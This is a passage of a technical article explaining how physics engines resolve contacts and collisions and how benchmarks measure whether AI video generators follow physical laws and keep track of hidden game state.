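How wrong they are depends on the scene. Take a box of mass M on top of a box of mass m, and treat each surface as a single contact. Let A be the floor's force on the lower box and B the force between the boxes. With g for the acceleration due to gravity, a sweep sets

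A = mg + B, then B = A × M/(m + M)

The correct value of A is (m + M)g. If both forces start at zero, each sweep multiplies the error in A by M/(m + M). For equal masses, the error halves with each sweep and falls to about 0.1 per cent of its initial value after 10 sweeps. But if the upper box has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and the lower one a gram, the factor is about 0.999999, and 99 per cent of the error remains after 10,000 sweeps.

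Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, simulated a stack with these masses and a limit of 10,000 iterations. Every solver that worked contact by contact reached the limit without finding the solution, and the cubes moved unrealistically. Solvers that treated all the contacts together handled the stack, though each of their iterations takes more computation. MuJoCo's developers report that 10 sweeps are enough for typical robot models, with results in practice indistinguishable from the best solution. The two findings are compatible because few robots involve mass ratios as extreme as a tonne resting on a gram. A warm start from the previous step also helps, especially with piles already at rest.

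Stopping the solver early breaks some conditions more than others. In projected Gauss–Seidel, each correction clamps the force to its allowed range, so contacts never pull and friction never exceeds the engine's limit, even after one sweep. Non-penetration can still fail, because the floor's force may be too small to keep the box from sinking.

The engine then has to push the box out. At 60 steps a second, removing a one-centimetre overlap in a single step would move the box at 0.6 metres per second, a visible jump. ODE (Open Dynamics Engine) and Bullet therefore let users set the share of the overlap to remove per step. At one half, the overlap shrinks from a centimetre to less than a tenth of a millimetre in seven steps, if the solver finds the correct forces and the contact geometry doesn't change.

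### Softened contact in MuJoCo

MuJoCo drops strict complementarity and makes every contact slightly soft, so that it gives way in proportion to the force on it. This makes the contact problem convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a false minimum, and ensures that it always has exactly one solution. Users can make contacts very stiff, but not perfectly hard. The engine described in Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* uses the same approach and accepts small constraint violations in return for stability at large time steps.

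Softening contacts causes small physical errors. A box at rest sinks slightly into the floor. Static friction disappears, because a softened contact can exert a sideways force only if something is moving or accelerating. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slowly slips down however hard the fingers press.

The simplification that makes the contact problem convex also links sliding to separation, so a box pushed across a table rises off it. In the basic form of this model, the box hovers at a height of h × μ × its sliding speed, where h is the time step and μ is the coefficient of friction. At one metre per second with μ = 0.4, the gap is 0.4 millimetres for a time step of a millisecond and 6.7 millimetres for a sixtieth of a second.

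MuJoCo's developers defend the model by arguing that all real materials deform and that the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft on purpose. They add that an object that has sunk into a soft surface would rise a little when pushed sideways. Le Lidec and colleagues reply that MuJoCo derives the softness from how easily the bodies respond to forces, not from any property of their materials, and they call it a numerical trick. Their objection seems right about the default values, since a steel foot and a rubber foot of the same mass and shape would get the same softness. It is weaker when a user has adjusted the contact parameters to match measurements of a real robot.

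### How a fast body passes through a wall

All these methods assume that collision detection has found the contact. In a game that runs 60 steps a second, a body travelling at 100 metres per second moves 1.67 metres per step. If a wall is 0.2 metres thick, the body can be in front of it at one step and behind it at the next. The engine never detects an overlap, so the solver has no contact to resolve and the body passes through the wall, an error called tunnelling. For a very small body that starts at a random distance, the chance that a step ends inside the wall is 0.2/1.67, or 12 per cent. Even then, the engine may push the body out on the far side if that is nearer.

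Checking positions alone is certain to catch such a body only if it moves no more than the wall's thickness in one step. At 60 steps a second, that limits its speed to 12 metres per second. Reliably catching a body moving at 100 metres per second would take 500 steps a second.

Continuous collision detection instead tests the path between the two positions. If the body starts the step 1.2 metres from the wall, it reaches the surface after 0.012 seconds, 72 per cent of the way through. The engine can move it to that point, calculate the impact and then simulate the rest of the step. Another version needs less computation and treats the wall as a possible contact while the body is still approaching. The complementarity condition above allows for a positive gap, so the solver slows the body just enough for it to end the step at the surface. But solvers usually treat the surface as an infinite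 plane, so a body that should have passed the edge of the wall may bounce where there is no wall.

Continuous collision detection doesn't stop every case of tunnelling. Engines often apply it only to bodies that the developer has marked, because it takes extra computing time. Some engines test only straight-line motion, so a thin rod spinning on the spot can still pass through something. A ball caught between two closing walls may hit them more times in one step than the engine will process. Even when the engine detects a contact, the solver may fail to hold it, so a heavy press can squeeze a light box through a thin floor.

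Event-driven simulators find the time of every contact and end the time step there, which makes them more accurate but considerably slower than fixed-step simulators. Le Lidec and colleagues write that complex scenes make this approach impractical for robotics, so most modern robotics simulators use fixed steps.

### Engines compared on the same tasks

Physics engines were built for different purposes. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes ODE, Bullet and PhysX as products of animation and games, where motion mainly had to look plausible, and contrasts them with robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and Drake. To test how such differences affect motion, Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the contact solvers of several engines within one program, keeping everything else the same to isolate the effect of the contact model. The engines as shipped may behave somewhat differently.

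In one test, a cube slid across a flat surface. ODE, Bullet and PhysX commonly replace Coulomb's circular friction limit with a four-sided one, which caps friction along two axes separately and so allows up to 41 per cent more along the diagonals. With this limit, the cube drifted sideways. With the convex model behind MuJoCo and Drake, it bounced and lost energy at a rate clearly different from the one calculated by hand. The model in RaiSim, another robotics simulator, came closer but dissipated too little energy. Only the unsimplified conditions closely matched the calculation. In a related test, where the pull on a one-kilogram cube rose from 0 to 20 newtons over a second, the convex model's error was proportional to the time step.

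The next test used a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. On flat ground with good grip (μ = 0.9), the choice of contact model hardly affected its walking speed. On slippery ground (μ = 0.3) with bumps of about 10 centimetres, the speeds soon differed between models, and projected Gauss–Seidel sometimes reached its iteration limit before solving the unsimplified conditions. The paper concludes that no existing approach was fully satisfactory, since each gave up some accuracy, robustness or speed.

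Comparisons of complete engines haven't produced a winner either. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) reviews two such studies. In one, which compared seven engines, Bullet did best overall but not on every task. The other compared four engines and found no consistent leader. Later rankings conflict. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* cites a test against real-world data in which Bullet's Python version beat MuJoCo, but *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) rates Bullet as less precise than MuJoCo. Both of these papers favour the engine that their own software uses, so a developer would do better to test engines on the task at hand.

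Even a perfect solver would leave some error, because the contact equations are approximations. Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, fitted six common models to measured impacts. They found limits on how well any rigid-body model could match the measurements, and the best-fitting parameters were hard to interpret physically.

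### Which promises are exact

The table sorts a physics engine's guarantees by strength. "Exact" means exact up to rounding in the physical quantities, assuming the code has no bugs.

| Promise | How firmly it holds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The chest opens only for a player with the key | Exact | No other code can open the lid |
| A hinge stored as one angle stays together | Exact | Nothing else, since a detached lid has no representation |
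| Contacts never pull, and friction stays within the engine's limit | Exact in projected Gauss–Seidel, even if it stops early | The shape of the limit, which may differ from Coulomb's |
| A hinge held by solver forces stays together | To a tolerance | Number of sweeps, mass ratios |
| Resting bodies don't overlap | To a tolerance | Number of sweeps, mass ratios, softness of contacts |
| A swinging body neither gains nor loses much energy | Depends on settings | Integrator, time step, type of mechanism |
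| A fast body stops at a wall | Depends on settings | Time step, wall thickness, continuous detection |

A discrete rule that depends on a physical quantity can give the wrong result even when the engine applies it exactly. Suppose a game awards a point whenever a ball overlaps an invisible zone 0.2 metres deep inside a hoop. If the engine checks for overlap only at the end of each step, a small ball moving at 100 metres per second will usually pass through the zone between checks, and the player gets no point. The developer can fix this by testing whether the line between the ball's old and new positions crosses the zone.

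If only a chest's solid lid keeps players from the treasure inside, the treasure's safety depends on the solver and the time step, and a player might manage to push a hand through the wood. Designers can avoid this problem by having the "take" action check that the chest is open. The hand may still pass through the lid on screen, but the player can't take the treasure.

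## Whether generated motion obeys physical laws

Someone testing a physics engine can check whether a hand has passed through a lid by reading both positions from the stored state. To check a generated video against Newton's laws, they first have to work out from the pixels what moved, how far and how long it took.

### Gravity without a ruler or a clock

To check whether a ball in a generated clip falls under normal gravity, a tester needs to know the clip's scale and playback speed, and the clip alone doesn't establish either. A ball released from rest falls a distance h = ½gt², so the tester can calculate g = 2h/t² and compare it with the real value of 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose the ball falls 480 pixels in 12 frames, which is half a second at 24 frames per second. If it is a tennis ball and 480 pixels correspond to 1.2 metres, g is 9.6. If it is a beach ball, the same 480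 pixels may correspond to 3 metres, which makes g 24. If the clip shows a 1.2-metre fall at half speed, the fall really took a quarter of a second and g is 38.

In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for clips of 3, 5 and 8 seconds starting from the same picture of a ball on a track. Three of the four stretched the ball's run almost in proportion to the length of the clip. Because g depends on the square of the time, apparent gravity was 5.6 to 7.3 times higher in the 3-second clips than in the 8-second ones. An estimate of g from clips of a single length would therefore mostly reflect the length chosen.

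A relational test avoids the problem by comparing two objects in the same clip. If two balls fall from heights h₁ and h₂ in times t₁ and t₂, then h₁ = ½gt₁² and h₂ = ½gt₂². Dividing one equation by the other gives

h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)²

A ball dropped from four times as high as another should take twice as long to land, whatever the size of the balls. This ratio doesn't depend on the value of g. Heights can be measured in pixels if both balls are equally far from the camera, because the unknown scale cancels, and times can be measured in frames if the clip runs at a steady speed.

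A generator could pass this test with the Moon's gravity, as long as it applied the same gravity to both balls, so the test measures consistency more than accuracy. It still catches many errors. For example, if the balls fell at constant speed, the one dropped from four times the height would take four times as long.

### Paired objects in Principia

For *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing systems, from pairs of this kind. They filmed 401 real scenes and edited the backgrounds and lighting of some to bring the total to 529. Each generator receives a text description of the experiment and the first frame, with the experimenter and apparatus removed by an image editor. Software then tracks the two objects through the generated clip and measures their motion in pixels.

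The scenes cover eight phenomena: falling, bouncing, sliding with friction, rolling, projectiles, collisions, pendulums and springs. Two blocks of different mass that slide down equal slopes should arrive together, because their acceleration, g(sin θ − μ cos θ), depends on the slope angle θ and the friction coefficient μ but not on the mass. A hollow cylinder should take up to 15 per cent longer to roll down a slope than a solid one of equal mass and radius, because its mass is further from the axis, which makes it harder to set spinning.

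For most phenomena, the score compares two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that the law makes equal:

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

For the sliding blocks, the score is based on the two arrival times. A difference of about 10 per cent gives a score of 0.95, and if one block takes twice as long as the other, the score is still 0.67. Projectiles and collisions are scored more coarsely, by how often the object that should travel further does so.

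The open model Wan2.2, in its version with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had the highest average score of the six generators, 0.419. Google's Omni averaged 0.409 and Veo 3.1 averaged 0.379, while the lowest average was 0.148. Omni reached 0.85 on the sliding blocks, but no generator exceeded 0.08 on collisions. Real footage scored between 0.88 for springs and 1.00 for collisions and projectiles, so faults in the measuring software can explain only a small part of the gap. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard benchmark of visual quality.

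An average score of 0.42 can result from two quite different kinds of failure. Some clips are unusable because the balls hover or the blocks never start to slide. The main text of *Principia* describes filtering these out before scoring, but its appendix gives them a score of zero. If the zeros count, a generator could average 0.42 by producing hovering balls half the time and fairly good physics (0.84) the other half. It could also score 0.42 on every clip, which would mean that one quantity was nearly four times the other. The large spread within each generator's results fits a mixture of good and bad clips better. For example, Wan2.2's scores for falling balls have a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

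Larger networks did better overall, but unevenly. Wan2.2 improved from 0.205 with 5 billion parameters to 0.419 with 14 billion, with large gains on friction, bouncing and falling, but its collision score fell from 0.067 to 0.017. NVIDIA's Cosmos-2.5 improved less, from 0.148 with 2 billion parameters to 0.199 with 14 billion, and got worse at bouncing. These declines are small compared with the variation between scenes, so they are weak evidence that increasing size does harm. There is better evidence that size helps models follow some laws far more than others, though it comes from only two model families.

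Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested whether four vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, could spot violations of physical laws. The best judged 66 per cent of the videos correctly, and the others 50 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. This is a good reason to measure motion directly rather than ask another AI system whether it looks right.

### Forty tasks, from pendulums to melting ice

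Direct measurement was mostly limited to mechanics until October 2026, when *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension. The paper tested eight generators on 40 tasks, running each generator four times per task, for a total of 1,280 videos.

Many of the tests use ratios within a single object's motion. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance R = v²/g and rises to a height H = v²/(4g), so H/R should be 1/4 at any speed or gravity. A wheel that rolls without slipping should move forward at its radius times its rotation rate. The software turns most errors e into a score of 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a sets the tolerance for each measurement. The test of how a pendulum's period depends on its length uses a = 0.20, so an error of 20 per cent halves the score.

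A vision-language model also rates each clip from 0 to 100 for whether the objects stay identifiable and the experiment takes place. This rating makes up 15 per cent of the total score and physics the other 85 per cent, but a clip rated below 80 scores zero for physics. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. The lowest score was 18.81. Wan2.2, which led in *Principia*, came fifth with 35.66, so a generator's rank depends heavily on which tests are used and which other generators are included.

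To test the measurements, Gao and colleagues made 480 simple animations directly from the equations. These scored 97.53 on average with the vision-language model's check switched off. Gao and colleagues did not report a score for real footage, which would be a harder test of the software because animations have clean outlines and no camera noise.

Scores on individual tasks are more informative than the total. All eight generators scored above 93 on communicating vessels, where water settles at the same level in connected containers. A generator could draw that stable, familiar arrangement without getting the flow right. Free fall has no such stable end state, and its average score was only 26.61, even though every clip passed the consistency check.

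Two tasks with melting ice are harder to pass by familiarity. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level should fall, because the stone displaces less water at the bottom than it did while the ice kept it afloat. Seedance scored 95.61 on the plain ice, but every generator got zero for physics on the ice with the stone. A generator that had learned only that the water level usually stays the same when ice melts, and nothing about displacement, would produce the same pattern as Seedance.

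### Comparison with real recordings

Physics-IQ, an older benchmark from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025), compares generated video with recordings of 66 real experiments, one of which has a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes. A generator receives the start of each recording and continues it for five seconds. Software then compares the generated and real versions on where, when and how much the picture changes, and on the colours of individual pixels. Because no two runs of an experiment are identical, the team filmed each one twice and set the similarity between the two takes at 100 per cent. The best generator at the time scored 29.5 per cent.

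*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano et al., 2026) audited the benchmark and found that, of its 198 test videos, 69 had wrong or unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The team rewrote the descriptions and removed the stray movement from the reference footage. They also changed the scoring so that each experiment counts equally and a second real take of any experiment gets full marks.

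These changes reordered the six generators tested. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.46, where 1 would mean no change. Wan2.2 dropped from first to third, and xAI's Grok Imagine Video took the lead with 34.8 out of 100. On the original benchmark, with the original descriptions, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 but 12.7 in April 2026. The score of a generator that runs on a company's servers may therefore hold only for the date of the test.

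Comparing a generated video with a recording also penalises some physically correct motion. If a generated domino falls slightly later than the real one, or a ball rolls off at a different but possible angle, the video loses points even though it breaks no physical law. Relational tests avoid this problem, but they need objects that software can track, which rules out splashes and smoke.

### Laws or examples

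These scores measure how often generated motion fits a law, not whether the generator has learned the law or is reproducing similar examples from its training. One way to investigate this is to have the generator identify the law. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of 400 mechanics problems, tests separately whether a generator can copy the quantities written on a picture, pick the right formula from four and produce the motion. A version of Wan2.2 scored 0.92 for copying the quantities, almost zero for the formula and 0.20 for the motion. The best video generator averaged 0.473 over all parts. However, the formula test is weak evidence about motion because the answer has to appear as legible text in a video, and a network could follow a law perfectly without being able to write it down.

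A better option is to control the training data. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators on simulated two-dimensional videos of moving and colliding shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Predictions within the range of that data were almost perfect. Predictions for new combinations of familiar elements improved as the data became more varied. Outside the training range, the generators failed even with larger networks and more data. They seemed to imitate the closest training example, with closeness depending most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape.

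In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with richer scenes and with actions as input. They trained a separate network for each of eight simulated tasks and tested it on scenes like those in training and on scenes with one controlled change. The table gives the mean squared error on the moving parts of the picture, multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Change outside the training range | Error inside | Error outside |
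|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Stacking cubes | Position of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Moving cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Two-link arm | Region of the goal | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pushing sand | Number of grains | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | Region of the goal | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Pushing rope | Length of the rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |

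The errors grew by very different amounts. Xue and colleagues single out the robot arm and the cloth, where the error rose most in absolute terms, and conclude that the network still relies heavily on visual patterns. The rope's error grew most in proportion, becoming almost five times as large. The error for the cubes barely rose, but an extra cube responds to a push just as the others do, so that test resembles Kang's new combinations more than a new speed or force. Pixel error is also a rough measure of physical accuracy, since a larger cloth changes more pixels as it moves. Some failures are easier to interpret, such as a cube suddenly vanishing in a few of the changed scenes and part of the water disappearing in others.

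### When the text decides what happens

Developers of commercial generators rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell what range of events it covers. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) used "out of distribution" more loosely, for events that depart from routine. They collected 1,487 real videos of accidents, such as a running child tripping, cut each at the moment the accident became unavoidable, and had four generators continue them.

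Without a hint, the continuation showed the same event in only 6.8 to 14.0 per cent of the clips that human reviewers could judge. The generators mostly returned the scene to calm, routine activity. The team then added to the text a warning written by another AI system that had seen only the footage before the cut. The share rose for all four generators, to 62.2 per cent for Alibaba's Wan-2.7 and to between 9.3 and 19.4 per cent for the others. The footage therefore contained enough information to foresee many of the accidents. Wan-2.7 could generate the falls and spills, but it seldom did so without the warning. The size of its improvement is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 46 to 78 per cent and an automated judge counted only 13.2 per cent of its clips as matches.

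Text can also lead a generator to show the right outcome after motion that would not have caused it. *Motion Without State* includes scenes in which a ball should bounce off three sloping plates and land in a tray. When the text described the ball coming to rest in the tray, it did so in 98 to 100 per cent of clips from six of the seven generators tested. To check whether the bounces justified this, the team took the ball's position and speed after its last correct bounce and let a physics simulator finish the run. Arrival rates in the simulator were 14 to 76 percentage points lower. When the text didn't mention where the ball would end up, the generators' arrival rates fell by 33 to 96 points. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the balls also moved more slowly and some clips ended too early.

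Correcting an unclear description can reveal part of the outcome that the generator is meant to predict. In one Physics-IQ experiment, a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck. The original description doesn't say how fast the ball is moving, and one generator made it stop before reaching the duck. The corrected description says that the ball "hits the rubber duck", which removes a real ambiguity but also tells the generator that the ball reaches the duck.

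### Balls that climb too high

The clearest violations in *Motion Without State* come from a ball on a track with a hump. If the ball starts from rest at height h₀, conservation of energy limits its speed v at height h:

v² ≤ 2g(h₀ − h)

The right-hand side is negative above h₀, so the ball can't rise above that height without a push. The test needs no scale or clock, because the hump and the starting point are in the same picture. The text said only that the ball "moves along the track under gravity". Across nine generators, balls cleared 43 of 49 humps higher than the starting point. In videos from six of the generators, balls cleared every such hump. Wan2.2 did best, with balls clearing only two of six.

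To test whether each generator follows a consistent law of bouncing, the team estimated its bounciness and friction from clips with one plate and used them to predict clips with three. They first tried the method on a simulator with deliberately wrong bounciness, where it reduced the error in the ball's final direction from 12 degrees to between 1 and 3. Among the six generators with enough usable bounces, the method clearly improved the prediction only for Seedance 2.0. Even a law fitted to the three-plate clips themselves was wrong by 15 to 74 degrees, so these generators don't follow a law that is wrong but consistent.

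In the generated videos, the ball speeds up and slows down with the slope beneath it, often by roughly the right amount. A real ball is fastest at the bottom of each dip, because it gains speed all the way down. In eight of the nine generators, the ball reached its top speed earlier, between the steepest point and the bottom. This pattern fits a ball that keeps returning to a preferred speed, with the effect of a slope wearing off within 0.07 to 0.74 seconds. On a long, steady descent, the ball accelerated at most a third as much as it should. This also explains the ball's motion over the humps, where it slows on the way up but its speed doesn't depend on the total height it has climbed.

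The same patterns appeared when the first frame was a photograph of a real track, so the artificial look of the test pictures doesn't explain them. But the tests cover only a single rigid ball on a flat board, in clips of 3 to 8 seconds.

### Pendulums that follow an unwritten law

An experiment with hanging lamps in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that video generators can learn dynamics. The researchers further trained six generators on 5,206 simulated videos, each showing an earthquake shaking a ceiling with an object hanging from it. The generators received the ceiling's movement as both video and numbers, and learned to generate the object's response. Their training used only the usual denoising task, with no equation and no reward for correct physics. Before this training, none of the six had produced a normal swing in any of 60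 test cases.

The team then tested the generators on 400 new cases, with unfamiliar earthquakes, buildings, lengths or objects. Wan2.2 did best, with an average horizontal error of 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of one pixel. A network could score well here by reproducing similar training videos, so the team also halved the shaking midway, stopped it or switched to another record, changes that no training video contained. Wan2.2 followed 60 of the 63 altered versions accurately, and four of the other generators each followed at least 53.

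A more demanding test uses a detail of how pendulums swing. Without shaking or friction, the angle θ obeys

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and L is an effective length. For small angles, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and the period T₀ doesn't depend on how far the pendulum swings. At larger angles sin θ is smaller than θ, so the pull back to the centre is weaker and the period grows with the starting angle θ₀ (in radians):

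T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

A pendulum's period grows by 7.1 per cent as its amplitude increases from 10 to 60 degrees. This effect contributed only 0.74 per cent of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a network could have ignored it with little increase in error. Five of the six generators reproduced it when they were given two seconds of a true swing to continue. A generator counted as reproducing the effect if its typical result was closer to the true period than to a constant one, so it may not have matched the full 7.1 per cent. All six reproduced resonance, the strong response to shaking near the pendulum's own frequency, and five kept the object on the circular arc that a rigid rod requires.

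The generators often failed to start motion from a single image. Given one image of a pendulum at 60 degrees, HunyuanVideo-1.5 left it frozen in the air. Given two seconds of correct swinging that ended in the same position, it continued the swing, with a period that increased with the angle, as it should. Only Wan2.2 could start motion from one image, and it did so with three of four random seeds. *Principia* and *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* both start every clip from one frame, so a hovering ball in those benchmarks might come from a network that can continue a fall correctly but fails to start one.

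The lamp and hump experiments tested the same network, Wan2.2, after different training. It learned to follow a swinging lamp closely after training on thousands of pendulum videos, whereas in the hump experiment in *Motion Without State* it had only its general training on varied footage. The lamp results therefore show that such a network can represent a law of motion and apply it to new cases of the same kind, but not that ordinary footage teaches it laws in general. Wan2.2 did reproduce the swing for a lamp in a real photograph, although the lamps in its pendulum training videos were all rendered.

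Impacts seem to be harder for generators than smooth motion. When the team that ran the lamp tests added a double pendulum and a block that rocks on its base, the generators learned sustained swinging more faithfully than brief impacts. Collisions also gave the lowest scores in *Principia*, and the bounces in *Motion Without State* followed no single law. An impact may occupy only one or two frames, so it adds little to an error averaged over a whole video, but it determines the ball's later motion.

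### What a score can say about a law

A single clip of a ball rising above its starting point shows that a generator doesn't guarantee conservation of energy, provided the tracking is right and nothing pushes the ball. Flawless clips are much weaker evidence that it does, especially when there are few of them. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* has only four clips for each generator and task, so even if all four were flawless, the failure rate could still be up to 53 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

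A benchmark also can't confirm that a video obeys a law more precisely than it can measure the motion. Real footage of falling balls scores 0.934 in *Principia*, which corresponds to a mismatch of about 14 per cent between two quantities that should be equal. A generator with the same score might reproduce gravity exactly or be off by several per cent.

These benchmarks also use short clips in which the important objects stay in view, so they don't test hidden state. None of them included Genie 4 or GWM Worlds 2, whose sessions are much longer.

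A network can do well on every pendulum test and still be wrong at angles that were not tested. Suppose it has learned the approximation T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16) instead of the full law, where T₀ is the period for very small swings and θ₀ is the starting angle in radians. At 60 degrees the approximation gives a period of 1.069 T₀, while the true value is 1.073 T₀. A test on video would probably miss that difference. At 170 degrees, with a rigid rod in place of a string, the approximation gives 1.55 T₀, while the true value is 2.44 T₀. A physics engine computes the pull from sin θ at every step, so with a short enough time step the same code gives the right period at both angles.

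## State that is not on the screen

A pendulum's angle is visible in every frame, so a generator can continue the swing from recent frames. But many events in a game depend on facts that no recent frame shows. Persistence means that such a fact stays the same until a rule of the simulated world changes it, and that the rules keep applying to things off screen. If a player lights a candle, leaves the room and comes back ten minutes later, the candle should be shorter.

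A game engine can keep track of state that is not on the screen because its update, s' = f(s, a), depends on the current state s and the action a, not on the picture. A video generator's update depends on past frames and often on little else.

A video generator cannot reliably show the effects of a hidden fact that its input doesn't reveal. Suppose two saved games differ only in whether a closed bag contains the key to a chest. If nothing in the generator's input reveals the key, it shows the chest opening with the same probability p in both games. It is therefore right with probability p in the game with the key and 1 − p in the other. If the noise in each run is independent, the chance of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent, however long the generator is trained.

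Bags and walls can hide part of the world's state from a camera. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that sensing, limited resolution and compression also remove information, so different states of the world can produce indistinguishable video. For example, a coin can be hidden because it is smaller than a pixel, even if nothing covers it.

### What a stored state gives an engine

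Saving and loading let a player resume a game. They also let a tester start twice from the same moment, try to open a chest once with its key and once without, and attribute any difference to the key.

Stored values can also change off screen. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*, where a stray blow can leave lasting damage and a boss can come back into view in its form for the second phase of the fight. Engines sometimes limit off-screen change to save computing time. *Minecraft*, for instance, stops growing crops that are far from every player, but it keeps their stored height and resumes their growth when someone comes near.

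A game engine can keep exact counts, such as the coins in a purse, without showing them on the screen. Before the *Wukong* engine decides whether a blow lands, it checks the player's stamina, the time until a skill is available again, and the boss's position and stage of movement. Any other part of the program can read the same values. A guard's behaviour, for example, might depend on whether the player is within 20 metres.

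A single state can also serve several players. If c₁ and c₂ are two players' cameras, the engine draws g(s, c₁) for one and g(s, c₂) for the other. Both pictures use the same lid angle, so the chest can't be open for one player and shut for the other, except briefly because of network delays.

### GameNGen and its three seconds of history

GameNGen, the network that generated *Doom*, is a good historical test case because its developers described its memory in detail. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, 2024) trained an agent to play the game and recorded its sessions. They then trained a modified version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce each frame from the previous 64 frames and 64 actions, which is 3.2 seconds of history at 20 frames per second.

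Ten human raters watched short clips of the real game and of GameNGen side by side and tried to pick the real one. They were right 58 per cent of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60 per cent with 3.2-second clips, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a further 150 comparisons, using three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they were right half the time. This is good evidence that the picture doesn't decay, but almost no evidence about persistence. No clip lasted longer than the network's history, so raters couldn't notice if a monster killed a minute earlier had returned. GameNGen's developers, who knew what to look for, could often tell the two apart after a few seconds of play.

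Some facts did last for minutes. *Doom* displays the player's health, ammunition and available weapons on the screen, so the latest values are always in the window. When the player fires, the network has to draw a number one lower than the number in the previous frame. The picture is the only record of these values, so if the network copies a digit wrongly, it has nothing to correct the mistake from. If it misdrew a digit once in 10,000 frames on average, five minutes of play (6,000 frames) would have a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong number.

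The network relies on correlations for facts that aren't on the screen. Valevski and colleagues write that it can infer the player's location from the current view, and guess from the health and ammunition figures whether the enemies in an area are dead. Such guesses can be wrong. The agent in the recordings usually fired when enemies were present, and the network learned that the two go together but not that the enemies are the reason for the shooting. A player who keeps firing at nothing may therefore cause an enemy to appear.

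A longer history barely improved the measured quality. Valevski and colleagues trained versions with between 1 and 64 past frames and compared their predictions with the real next frame, using a standard score for pixel similarity (higher is better). The score rose from 20.94 with one frame to 22.03 with two, but only from 22.26 with four to 22.36 with 64. They conclude that using longer histories well would probably need a different design or training method. The small gain may also be partly due to the score itself, because most frames look the same whatever happened ten seconds earlier. A network could keep no record of which monsters had died, and its average score would barely drop.

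### One frame, two endings

WorldState-Bench, published in October 2026, directly measures the effect of hidden facts. In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two versions that share a first frame, an action and a rule. The versions differ in one hidden value, and the rule requires a different visible ending for each. In one example, a chest should open only if the player has the key. The team generated the shared frames with an image model and checked them for anything that gave away the hidden value.

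Each generator's text prompt gave the hidden value, the action and the part of the rule that applied, but did not describe the required final state. The two inputs therefore differ, so the 25 per cent ceiling doesn't apply. A vision-language model then used frames from each clip to classify its ending. This is easier than judging whether a motion obeys physics, which such models do poorly.

The best generators got both endings right in 32 per cent of pairs. The paper reports percentages, from which the number of pairs with one or no correct ending follows by subtraction:

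| Generator | Clips right (of 100) | Pairs with both right (of 50) | Pairs with one right | Pairs with neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 66 | 16 | 34 | 0 |
| Wan2.2 | 65 | 16 | 33 | 1 |
| Echo-WM Flash | 57 | 13 | 31 | 6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 57 | 10 | 37 | 3 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 48 | 8 | 32 | 10 |
| LongCat-Video | 47 | 4 | 39 | 7 |
| AlayaWorld | 37 | 6 | 25 | 19 |
| FantasyWorld | 34 | 4 | 26 | 20 |
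| InSpatio-World | 19 | 1 | 17 | 32 |
| Astra | 11 | 0 | 11 | 39 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 9 | 0 | 9 | 41 |

MiniMax-H3 was right on 66 per cent of single clips. If its errors were independent, it would get both endings right in 0.66², or 44 per cent, of pairs, and both wrong in about 12 per cent. Instead it got both right in 32 per cent and never got both wrong. In the other 34 pairs it drew the same ending twice, so one of the two clips was always right. These pairs account for just over half of its correct clips. A generator that ignored the hidden value and drew the same ending every time would score 50 per cent on clips and zero on pairs. The hidden value changed MiniMax-H3's ending in only about a third of pairs.

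InSpatio-World, Astra and HY-WorldPlay, the scene-exploration systems at the bottom of the table, failed differently. They rarely generated either the forbidden ending or the required one, and often their videos showed no recognisable event.

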